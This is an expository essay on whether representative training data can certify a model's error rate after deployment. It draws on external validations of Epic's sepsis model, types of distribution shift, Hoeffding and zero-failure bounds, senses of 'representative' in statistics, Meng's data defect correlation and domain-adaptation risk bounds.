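# Can Representative Training Data Certify How a Model Behaves After Deployment?

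## What a guarantee about a deployed model would have to say

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its developer collects cases with known answers, fits the model to some of them, tests it on others, and then releases it for use on cases whose answers aren't yet known. Developers, auditors and regulators who defend such a release often argue that the examples were representative of the world in which the model would work. "Representative" has more than one sense, but people who make this argument always hope that good performance on the examples will carry over to deployment. Statistical methods can guarantee this only under specific conditions, which often don't hold once the model is deployed.

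A hospital alarm system for sepsis did worse in independent tests than in its developer's own tests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of health-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk from their health record. In Epic's tests at three sites, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the independent tests in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Across 11 outside sites and more than 900,000 patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and averaged 0.65, so even the best outside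 result was below Epic's range. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that at one academic center the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

The change of hospitals explains only part of the gap. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) also point to how the model was built and scored. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects infection, and Epic had scored it against nonclinical labels. In the four health systems they studied, the original version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, while the updated version, tuned at each site on its own past patients, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's published range may well have been accurate for Epic's three sites, but any other hospital needed a statement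 about its own patients, and nobody had made one.

### Distributions and the ways they change

A case is an input together with its correct answer, and a distribution describes how likely each case is to occur. The training data come from the training distribution, P, and the cases that arise in use come from the deployment distribution, Q. A deployment shift is any difference between P and Q. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. A model's risk over a distribution is its average error on cases from that distribution. Developers can't observe risk directly, so they estimate it from a held-out sample, a set of labeled cases that they keep out of training and use only to measure the model.

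Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts the problem of deployment in one line:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Here f is the model, R_P and R_Q are its risks before and after the change of distribution, and Δ is the increase in risk. A held-out sample from P is evidence about R_P alone. For example, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) compared an intensive-care sepsis model's performance on patients from 2008–2010 with its performance on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 later patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Δ was therefore eight extra errors per 100 patients, and testing on the earlier patients, however careful, would not have revealed them.

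A distribution of cases can change in how often each input appears or in which answer is correct for it. Covariate shift changes only how often inputs appear. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. If a given chart still implied the same chance of sepsis, this was covariate shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the time of the first COVID-19 cases, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra alerts were mistakes.

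The same weeks also brought inputs outside the support of P, from patients with a disease that no earlier record could contain. A held-out sample from P cannot check a model on inputs like these. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) gives a constructed example of two models that differ only in the weight they put on one input. That input never varies in the test data, so the models' predictions, accuracy and calibration match exactly. When it varies in deployment, one model is right 82% of the time and the other 41%.

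Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, sepsis has competing definitions, so a hospital that switches from administrative labels to the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria will reclassify some charts whose measurements have not changed.

Finally, a model can shift the distribution through its own use. If an alert prompts treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose real accuracy stayed constant. When its alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, naive estimates understated the share of cases it caught by about 40% and the share of its alerts that were right by about 65%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, explain that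 this happens because the developer fitted the predictions to a world without the interventions that the model would later cause. This is formally concept shift, since the same chart now leads to a different outcome, but it deserves separate treatment because Q depends on the model. Q does not exist until the model is released, so nobody can sample from it beforehand.

These labels are easy to misuse. Calling a change "covariate shift" assumes that the correct answer for each input stayed the same, and Zhao stresses that using the name does not make this assumption true.

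### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a bound on how often a model fails, with evidence and assumptions that a third party can examine. It also specifies which failure it bounds, the distribution it covers, and the confidence level.

A guarantee of "accuracy at predicting sepsis" would be too vague, because the same model can do well or poorly on the same patients depending on how its predictions are evaluated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospitalizations. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised about six false alerts for every true one when it was judged once per hospitalization, by its highest relevant score. Its AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when its predictions were judged hour by hour, which is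 closer to what a nurse experiences.

The distribution matters just as much. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies systems that answer some requests and decline others, restricts every formal guarantee to the distribution that supplied the certification data. One of its test beds is CLINC, a collection of user requests, some of which fall outside the system's scope. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture, so the proportion can differ even within one benchmark. When out-of-scope requests make up 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system falls to 0.753. Exact reweighting for the new proportions brings it back to 0.935, but the system then answers only 45.5% of requests.

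A confidence level accounts only for randomness in sampling. A procedure with 95% confidence gives a false bound for at most 5% of the samples it might have received. That 5% does not cover the chance that Q differs from P, which has to be addressed by assumptions. Certificates come in three grades according to what they assume about deployment.

An assumption-free certificate holds whatever Q turns out to be. Some narrow certificates of this kind exist. For example, a dosing program that caps every output at 10 milligrams will not recommend 11, whichever patients arrive. We know this from the program's code, and a sample of patients adds no further evidence. Without assumptions about Q, data from P alone cannot put a useful bound on the error rate, because Q may include inputs that never occur under P, or the correct answers may change, and almost any error rate could result.

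A certificate's assumptions are testable if the certifier's data could show them to be false. A certifier with only a sample from P can test nothing about Q. Unlabeled inputs from deployment can refute the claim that input frequencies stayed the same, but they can't reveal a change in the answers to unchanged inputs. Labeled cases from deployment can reveal that change too, though a certifier who has them may as well measure the risk under Q directly. Even then, the test can be weak. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift in the answers within 2,000 probes. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a deployment bound with a separate term for each source of error, and warns that "Absence of alarm is not evidence of safety." Its alarms cannot detect one of those terms, which only labeled audits can settle.

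An assumption behind a certificate is untestable if no data available to the certifier could contradict it. Ansari and colleagues make such an assumption when they correct for treatments prompted by a model's alerts. Their method requires estimating the effect of treatment, which they can do only if no unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. The records cannot refute this assumption because they don't show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. The assumption may still be true, and medical knowledge may support it well, but an outsider examining the certificate has to judge an argument, which is harder than rerunning a test.

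### The case without shift

Suppose that Q equals P exactly, and that a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 held-out cases. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true risk could be higher if the sample happened to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality, in the one-sided form that *AutoSpec* (2024) sets out, limits how much higher. For n independent cases, the probability that the observed rate falls short of the true risk by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

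ε = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0122

so the risk is below about 3.2% at 95% confidence. (The two-sided version gives 3.4%.) Hoeffding's inequality is deliberately crude, since it uses only the fact that each error lies between 0 and 1. An exact binomial calculation on the same counts gives about 2.2%.

This calculation does not use the training data. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) begins by fixing the classifier, after which its errors on the held-out cases are independent draws with the same average. The 3.2% would hold however the developer arrived at the classifier, even if the training set had been tiny or badly skewed.

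Conversely, suppose the training data are perfect but there is no held-out sample. The task is a yes-or-no question on which half the correct answers are "yes" and inputs almost never repeat. The training set is a random sample of 10,000 cases from P. The model stores each case with its answer and replies "no" to everything else. It makes no errors on the training set, so someone who applied Hoeffding's formula to its training error would wrongly conclude that its risk is below 1.2%, when the true risk is about 50%.

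*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) identifies the mistake as applying the inequality to a model that the developer fitted to the same sample used to score it. The inequality does hold when the scoring sample is independent. A union bound can account for the fitting by replacing ln 20 in the formula with ln(20M), where M is the number of models that the fitting could have produced. Picking the best of a million models fixed in advance raises the allowance only from 1.2 points to 2.9. But a memorizer can produce every possible pattern of answers on 10,000 inputs, so M is at least 2^10,000 and the allowance is at least 59 points, which is more than the 50% error rate expected from a coin toss.

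A held-out sample can also lose its independence. If developers keep adjusting a model in response to its test score, the test cases gradually become training data. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statistical practice called for locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. When a model is trained on the web, evaluators do not know which test cases it has already seen. Hardt also notes that models often keep their ranking on a new dataset even though their accuracies change. A stable ranking helps in choosing between models but does little to support a certificate, which is a claim about a rate.

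The cases must also be independent of one another. The 31,951 hospitalizations that Tuttle and colleagues studied came from 25,760 patients, and the model produced a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. A certifier who counted millions of these scores toward n would get a bound far tighter than the evidence supports.

### What an average hides

Risk is an average, so it can be low even when a model performs poorly where it matters most. In the same hospitals, the AUROC was 0.86 over all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for about a quarter of the hospitalizations and 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. This gap was at least visible, because the group was large and its performance was measured separately.

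Rare failures can be missing from the sample. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 cases, the probability that 10,000 random cases contain no such failure is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. A model that passed this test without a failure would still fail an average of ten times a day if it handled a million cases a day.

A test with no failures supports a modest bound on the failure rate. If a model passes all 10,000 test cases, the largest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.2%, so the exact calculation is worth doing. At a million cases a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent, labeled cases with no failures.

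A certifier who suspects what triggers a failure can do much better by testing for that trigger directly. If a model goes wrong whenever a patient has a particular blood disorder, testing it on a handful of such patients will expose the problem. The certifier can then multiply the failure rate among those patients by the disorder's frequency to estimate how often it will cause failures overall. This works only for triggers that somebody has thought of.

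## What "representative" means, and how selection distorts a sample

A held-out sample supports a bound on a model's risk only if its cases are drawn at random from the distribution that the certificate covers. Developers seldom state this condition exactly and instead describe their data as representative. The European Union's AI Act also calls for data that are "sufficiently representative". Statisticians have used the word for more than a century without settling on one meaning.

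In four articles titled *Representative sampling* (1979–1980), the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected examples of the term from everyday writing, the sciences and statistics, and sorted them into nine senses.

| Sense | What the speaker claims | Can it support an inference about the population? |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The data are good | No, because it gives no reason |
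| Absence of selective forces | Nothing favored some cases over others | Yes, if a known random procedure chose the cases |
| Miniature | Each group appears in its true proportion | For the matched traits; for anything else, only with a further assumption |
| Typical or ideal case | This case resembles the average, or the model of its kind | No, because one case carries no information about variation |
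| Coverage | Every relevant group appears | It can show what occurs; it gives rates only with known group sizes and random selection within groups |
| Vague term, made precise later | Nothing yet | It depends on what follows |
| Specific sampling method | A named procedure chose the cases | Yes, if every member had a known chance of selection above zero |
| Permitting good estimation | Estimates from the sample will be accurate | Yes, but this restates the conclusion and still needs an argument |
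| Good enough for a purpose | The sample suits one stated question | Yes, for that question: one black swan refutes "all swans are white" |

Most senses of "representative" that can support an inference depend on how the cases entered the sample, but people more often mean how the sample looks. *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows with an example that requiring a sample to look right contradicts probability theory. Five random draws from a symmetric distribution will all land above the mean with probability 1/32, and many people would call such a sample unrepresentative. But if a representative sample had to include values on both sides of the mean, the range from its smallest to its largest value would always contain the mean. Five observations would then give a 100% confidence interval, which no statistician would accept.

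### Random draws and deliberate matches

Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed in 1895 that governments could study a whole country through a sample. He wanted the sample to be a miniature of the country, but he also wanted people to be picked by an impartial rule, such as the first letter of their surname. Kino Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that these two aims can conflict, since an impartial rule may pick a sample that doesn't resemble the country. Statisticians who cared most about resemblance turned to purposive selection, which means choosing cases so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Others preferred random selection. A 1926 report for the International Statistical Institute recommended both methods.

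That year the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the government destroyed the rest. They kept the records of 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that the sample's averages on seven traits matched the national ones. Neyman (1934) reported in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that the seven averages agreed well with the national ones, but the averages of other traits often did not. The spread of values within the sample agreed even less, including for the seven matched traits.

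Neyman traced the trouble to a hidden assumption that the quantity being estimated rises or falls in a straight line with the known trait (the "control") used to match the sample to the population. If it does, matching gives the right answer. He invented a population of 18 people in three groups of six, with control values of −1, 0 and +1. One possible sample has one person from each outer group and five from the middle group, so its average control is 0, as in the population. With a straight-line relationship, this sample's estimate is exactly right. Neyman then raised the quantity in the middle group alone. The true average became 3, but the sample average was 5.14, because the middle group made up five-sevenths of the sample and only a third of the population.

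Neyman's remedy was to apply the word "representative" to methods instead of samples. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician calculate a confidence interval that is wrong no more often than the stated rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Random sampling meets this standard, but purposive selection doesn't, because it rests on hypotheses that are "impossible to test except by an extensive enquiry", which would make the sample unnecessary. Neyman advised a Polish institute to divide the country into 113 strata and draw small districts at random within each. The institute sampled 1,621 of 123,383 districts, and he could calculate a limit on the error before anyone had census figures to compare with.

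Neyman persuaded most survey statisticians, but real surveys don't fit his theory neatly. Kino Zhao gives the example of the US National Comorbidity Survey, a study of mental illness that sampled as randomly as its budget allowed. Men made up 47.5% of its core sample and 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave men's answers extra weight. They adjusted for seven characteristics in all. A similar German survey adjusted for four, and an Australian one for none. Neyman's theory can't be used to decide which survey was right, because it justifies an inference by the procedure alone. It is also of little help when people decline to answer, because the respondents are then no longer a random sample.

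Kino Zhao therefore defends a modern form of purposive selection. In the 1970s the statisticians Richard Royall and Jay Herson showed that many estimates remain reliable even if the researcher is wrong about the shape of a relationship, provided that the sample's averages match the population's on every variable that the estimated quantity depends on. The researcher has to say which variables those are. For example, someone who estimates a nation's life expectancy from a sample of wealthy people might assume that life expectancy rises in proportion to wealth. A critic can reply that an extra dollar extends life less for the rich, and both can look for evidence. Zhao considers this an advantage over the usual practice in psychology, where researchers who can't sample at random recruit whichever undergraduates are available.

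Both approaches are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the sampler controls. Random sampling requires full control over selection but no knowledge of the population, while balance works with whatever data exist if the sampler knows which variables matter. Most training data come from old records or the web, where nobody controlled the selection. A developer who calls such data representative is therefore making an argument like Zhao's, and should name the relevant variables and defend the list.

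### How machine learning papers use the word

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found the old ambiguities of "representative" in machine learning, along with some new ones. Algorithms that summarize data select a "representative set", a subset that preserves the information in a larger dataset, wherever that dataset came from. Developers who split their data at random expect each part to be representative. Each part is representative of the original dataset, but the original may not resemble the data in deployment, even though the word easily suggests that it does. Some researchers also use "representative" for data with equal numbers from every group of users. When the groups differ in size, such data doesn't match their proportions in the population.

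In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) counted the senses of "representative" in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Of these, 108 came from NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, and 32 from ICCV, a computer vision conference. A paper could use several senses.

| Sense | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
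|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 66 | 27 |
| Presence or absence of selective forces | 41 | 7 |
| Miniature | 15 | 10 |
| Typical or ideal case | 14 | 4 |
| Claim without justification | 10 | 2 |

Papers that mentioned selective forces mostly did so to admit a limitation, such as a sample of students from the authors' own university. One paper made the sweeping, unjustified claim that its questions were representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because they came from long Wikipedia passages.

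"Representative" meant coverage in 93 of the 140 papers and miniature in 25. A dataset built for coverage includes rare cases more often than they occur, so a model's average error on a random part of it does not estimate its average error anywhere else. This is a problem only when someone reads the benchmark score as a deployment error rate.

### Miniature against coverage

A sample of ordinary size can't be a miniature of the population and also cover a small group well. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population and a certifier can label 10,000 cases. A miniature of that size contains ten members of the group. Even if the model gets all ten right, its failure rate in the group could still be as high as 26%, by the earlier calculation for a test with no failures. A certificate with that bound is close to useless for the group's members. A miniature would need a million cases to include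 1,000 of them.

The certifier could instead set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 places for the group. A perfect score on those would lower the bound on the group's error rate to 0.3%. But suppose the model is wrong on 30% of the group and 2% of everyone else. Its true risk is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 30%, or about 2.03%. In the coverage sample, where the group has a hundred times its natural share, the average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Reweighting the two groups corrects the average if the certifier knows their true sizes, but without reweighting, the same sample can't both bound the group's error rate this tightly and estimate the overall risk.

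The same conflict affects training. A developer who minimizes average error on a miniature has little reason to care about the group, since a model that failed every member would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off on US census data by training linear models to predict the logarithm of income. Each training sample contained 31,306 Californians and was either a miniature stratified by age, sex and race or a coverage sample that favored people unlike their neighbors in the data. Models trained on the miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832, but the coverage sample led to a smaller gap between the predictions for White people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the state's data.

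Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then applied the Californian models to the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. The coverage sample gave better predictions in 41 of these 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. The miniature therefore gave better predictions when deployment matched training, but usually worse ones when it differed. This is one task with a very simple model, although they found the same pattern when training on Massachusetts. They also warn that their coverage method helps a minority only if its members look unusual in the data.

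Neyman allowed an exception to random sampling for researchers who want to know how one variable depends on another. They do better to pick people with widely spread values, because a line fitted through widely spaced points has a more certain slope than one fitted through a cluster.

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved a more extreme version of this. If one-way functions exist, a learner that must run in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can do better when its training cases come from a different distribution than its test cases, even if the learning method suits the test distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist.

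In this construction, each function to be learned gives a yes-or-no answer to every string of n bits, and the answers depend on a secret key of n bits. On nearly all inputs, the answers look random to anyone without the key. On n special inputs, the answers are the bits of the key. If the test draws inputs uniformly from all 2^n strings, a learner that trains on the same distribution practically never sees a special input (for n = 100, the chance per case is below one in 10^28), so it can do hardly better than guess. A learner that trains only on the special inputs learns the key from their answers and can then answer every input correctly.

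Pérez-Guijarro concedes that the example depends on some cases being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether natural tasks behave this way. The result also does not hold for a learner with unlimited computing time, which could try every key. Still, the proof shows that matching the deployment distribution is not always the best way to train a model, though it has no bearing on how to test one.

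### The error that selection causes

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows exactly how far a sample's average can be from the population's average when the sample doesn't reflect the population. The derivation takes only a few lines.

Each member of a population has a value G, such as 1 for a person who plans to vote for Donald Trump and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for members who are in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let E stand for the average over the whole population. Then E(R) is f, the share of the population in the sample. The sample average is E(RG)/E(R), because members with R = 0 contribute nothing to it. Its error is

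E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)] / f = Cov(R, G) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). If ρ is the correlation between R and G, and σ is the standard deviation of G, then

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is zero if members with high values are as likely to be in the sample as members with low ones. The second factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and the third on how much the population's values vary. The identity requires no assumption about probability, so it holds for any sample whose recorded values are true.

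The identity also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of m members has a typical error of about σ/√m when m is small relative to the population. Setting the two errors equal and solving for m gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applied this to the polls before the 2016 US presidential election. His rough guess was that all the polls of the final weeks contained answers from about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. He used a large election survey and the official results to estimate a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters. With f = 0.01, m is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400, so the 2.3 million answers were about as informative as 400 random ones.

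A correlation of −0.005 reflects only a slight difference in behavior. In an evenly split electorate, it arises if 0.95% of Trump voters and 1.05% of other voters answer the pollsters. The respondents then split 47.5 to 52.5, an error of 2.5 points. Meng calls this problem the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Anyone who treated the 2.3 million respondents as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than 0.1 points around an estimate that is off by 2.5 points.

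In a random sample, the typical size of ρ is 1/√N for a population of N. For the 231 million eligible voters of 2016, that is about 0.00007, about 76 times smaller than the correlation in Meng's example. Without random selection, there is no reason to expect ρ to be this small, and for a given ρ, the loss of accuracy relative to a random sample grows with the population. A correlation of 0.05, which many researchers would dismiss as negligible, makes a sample of half the electorate, 115 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

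A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small random survey if it covers enough of the population. Meng compares a 1% random survey in which 60% of people respond with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The administrative dataset is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If it covers only half the population, the factor drops to 13. The comparison depends on the share of the population covered, not the number of rows, and for most training data that share is tiny. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, also note that surveys with higher response rates do not, in general, have smaller errors from non-response. People who are persuaded to answer may differ from the rest as much as eager respondents do.

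This also applies to testing a machine learning model if G is 1 for each case the model gets wrong and 0 otherwise, so that the average of G over the population is the model's risk. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 100 million cases, so that σ is 0.3, and is tested on a held-out set of one million. If the cases it gets wrong are slightly less likely to end up in the set, with ρ = −0.005, the measured error is too low by 0.005 × √99 × 0.3, or 1.5 points. The certifier measures 8.5%, adds the 0.12 points that Hoeffding's inequality allows for a million cases, and certifies with 95% confidence that the risk is below 8.7%, although it is actually 10%. A larger set with the same slight selection would only make the bound look tighter.

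Every case in the held-out set has R = 1, so the set alone contains no information about how R varies with G. A certifier who has only the sample therefore cannot test the claim that ρ is close to zero. Meng could estimate ρ for 2016 only because an election eventually counted everyone.

### Surveys with a known answer

COVID-19 vaccination was another rare case in which surveys could be checked against an official count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined three American surveys. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey got about 75,000 responses per wave, and an online panel run by Axios and Ipsos got about 1,000 a week. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and Household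 Pulse overestimated it by 14. The small Axios-Ipsos panel, whose organizers recruited much more carefully, came close to the official count.

With σ near 0.5, a random sample of about nine people typically has an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues likewise equate the 250,000 weekly responses with a random sample of about ten. A data defect correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce an error this large.

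Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for India in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*. The large Facebook-based survey missed the official first-dose vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, and a much smaller probability survey missed it by 14. A random design therefore does not guarantee a small error when people can choose whether to respond. The Facebook data did better at measuring changes over time and differences between women and men. If a survey overrepresents vaccinated people by a similar amount in two consecutive weeks, subtracting one week's figure from the other's cancels most of the error.

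### Representative of a population for a given quantity

The Indian respondents were thus a poor sample for estimating the level of vaccination but a better one for estimating its trend. Meng's identity explains how this is possible. R is fixed once the sample exists, but ρ is the correlation between R and a particular G, so ρ depends on the choice of G. A sample is representative only for a given quantity, and a claim that it is representative is incomplete unless it names that quantity.

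Matching a sample to the population on age or region corrects its mix of ages or regions. Whether it corrects anything else depends on what drives selection within each group. If 60% of people in every age group are vaccinated, and vaccinated people are one and a half times as likely to respond, a sample that matches the population's ages perfectly will still show 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, as vaccinated, and no check on age could reveal the error. The same problem occurred in the Household Pulse survey, where the Census Bureau weighted respondents to match the country on education, race, age and sex, but the vaccination estimate was still 14 points off.

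Each trait added to the match multiplies the number of combinations to account for. Chasalow and Levy describe an ideal of "universal representativeness", in which a sample matches its population on every variable at once, and explain that it is impossible because the combinations would have to match too. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard got 54 groups from only three traits. Matching is also limited to traits that somebody recorded. For the sepsis models discussed earlier, a hospital could match its patients to another hospital's by age and sex but miss that its own doctors order antibiotics sooner, which changes the data the model receives.

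For a machine learning model, the relevant quantity is its pattern of errors. Two models make different errors on the same held-out set and so have different data defect correlations, which means the set may measure one model's performance accurately and overstate the other's. Certifying a dataset once for every model trained or tested on it would therefore require ρ to be small even for the errors of models that don't exist yet. A random draw from the deployment distribution achieves this for models fixed without looking at the draw, but matching on a list of traits does not.

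### The case against representative samples

Some epidemiologists think that the effort to get representative samples is often misplaced. *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) argues that science looks for causes that operate generally, and that studies find them by making clean comparisons. A group of similar people is often better for that than a cross-section of the public, because fewer other differences can confuse the comparison. For example, a study of British doctors found that smoking causes lung cancer, and the finding applied to everyone else even though doctors were a very unusual sample of the public. If researchers want to know whether an effect differs between the young and the old, they need plenty of people from both groups, but the sample doesn't have to match each group's share of the population.

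Chasalow and Levy quote a version of the argument in which representativeness may be essential for opinion polls and public health but is "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". One published reply objected to defining science this narrowly and defended the value of describing how common diseases are and who has them.

The argument also faces objections on its own terms. If an effect differs from person to person, its average depends on who is in the study. Selection can also create associations that don't exist in the population. Suppose two unrelated traits are each present in half of all people. If people with at least one of the traits join a study at a rate of 50%, and people with neither at 10%, then among participants the second trait appears in 50% of those who have the first and in 83% of those who lack it. A researcher would find a strong link between the two unrelated traits.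 A clean comparison within the study can't correct this, because the distortion comes from who joined.

So the dispute is about whether the thing under study works the same way outside the sample. The effect of tobacco smoke on lungs largely does, but in psychology the question is often contested. Kino Zhao recounts a long argument over whether findings about Western undergraduates apply to humanity. One side cites evidence, itself disputed, that people in some cultures don't see the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Other researchers replied that much economic behavior is universal, so any group of subjects is informative about it. To settle the argument, researchers have to study people outside the sample, because inspecting the sample can't show whether those people differ.

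The same difficulty arises as time passes. The epidemiologists Ellen Nohr and Jørn Olsen, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, observed that representativeness is specific to a time and place and is therefore always historical. Even a perfect random sample of last year's patients may not represent this year's.

In Rothman's distinction, an error-rate certificate is like a poll. It states how often a model fails in a particular population of cases, as a poll states how many voters favor a candidate, and a causal finding from an unusual group can't replace that count. Training data are more like the doctors, because a developer may have good reason to collect unusual cases if the model can learn something from them that holds generally. The developer must then test on other data whether that lesson holds.

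## Bounds that carry an error rate from training data to deployment

Developers often can't run that test before release because nobody has labeled any cases from deployment, but they may still have the inputs. A hospital considering a sepsis model has its own patients' charts, even if no clinician has reviewed them to decide who had sepsis. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies what such unlabeled inputs can add to labeled training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved the field's best-known result, an upper limit on a model's risk in deployment, in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

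The result applies to yes-or-no questions and to a class of models chosen in advance, such as all linear classifiers over a given list of measurements. With high probability, every model f in the class satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d + s + λ

The deployment risk is at most the sum of the training risk, half the divergence between the two input distributions, a sampling term, and the joint error. The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between P and Q, counting only differences that models in the class could detect. The sampling term s accounts for the error in estimating d from finite samples. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of training risk and deployment risk that any single model in the class achieves.

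### Deriving the bound

D_P(f, g) is the share of training inputs on which two models f and g give different answers, and D_Q(f, g) is the same share for deployment inputs. Let h* be the model that achieves the joint error, so R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = λ.

Wherever f is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + D_Q(f, h*)

This is the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement playing the part of a distance. Now define the discrepancy, disc, as the largest difference between D_Q(g, g′) and D_P(g, g′) for any two models g and g′ in the class. Since f and h* are one such pair,

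D_Q(f, h*) ≤ D_P(f, h*) + disc

Finally, if f and h* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong, so

D_P(f, h*) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h*)

Substituting each line into the one before gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + disc + R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = R_P(f) + disc + λ

Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as twice the discrepancy, so the bound contains half of it. The sampling term appears when an estimate replaces the true divergence.

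For example, suppose f errs on 3% of training cases, h* errs on 1% of cases in each distribution, and the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 10 points between the distributions. The deployment risk is then at most 3 + 10 + 2 = 15%. Swapping P and Q in the argument gives a lower bound on the deployment risk. Together, the two bounds mean that the risks differ by at most disc + λ. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which presents a method for estimating performance after a shift, still relies on this two-sided version.

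### Telling training inputs from deployment inputs

Ben-David and colleagues first proved a bound with a more familiar distance, based on the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. But for arbitrary distributions, that distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples, and it counts differences that could never affect the models. Discrepancy counts only sets of inputs on which two models in the class disagree. If every model in the class uses only temperature and heart rate, a change in where patients live increases the discrepancy only if it also changes their temperatures or heart rates.

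A certifier can estimate the discrepancy by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. The certifier mixes equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, marks which is which, and looks for the classifier that sorts them best. Each candidate classifier comes from a pair of models in the class and answers "deployment" wherever the two disagree (or wherever they agree). If the best candidate has accuracy a, then

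disc = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a discrepancy of 0. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5, and 100% gives 1, which makes the bound useless.

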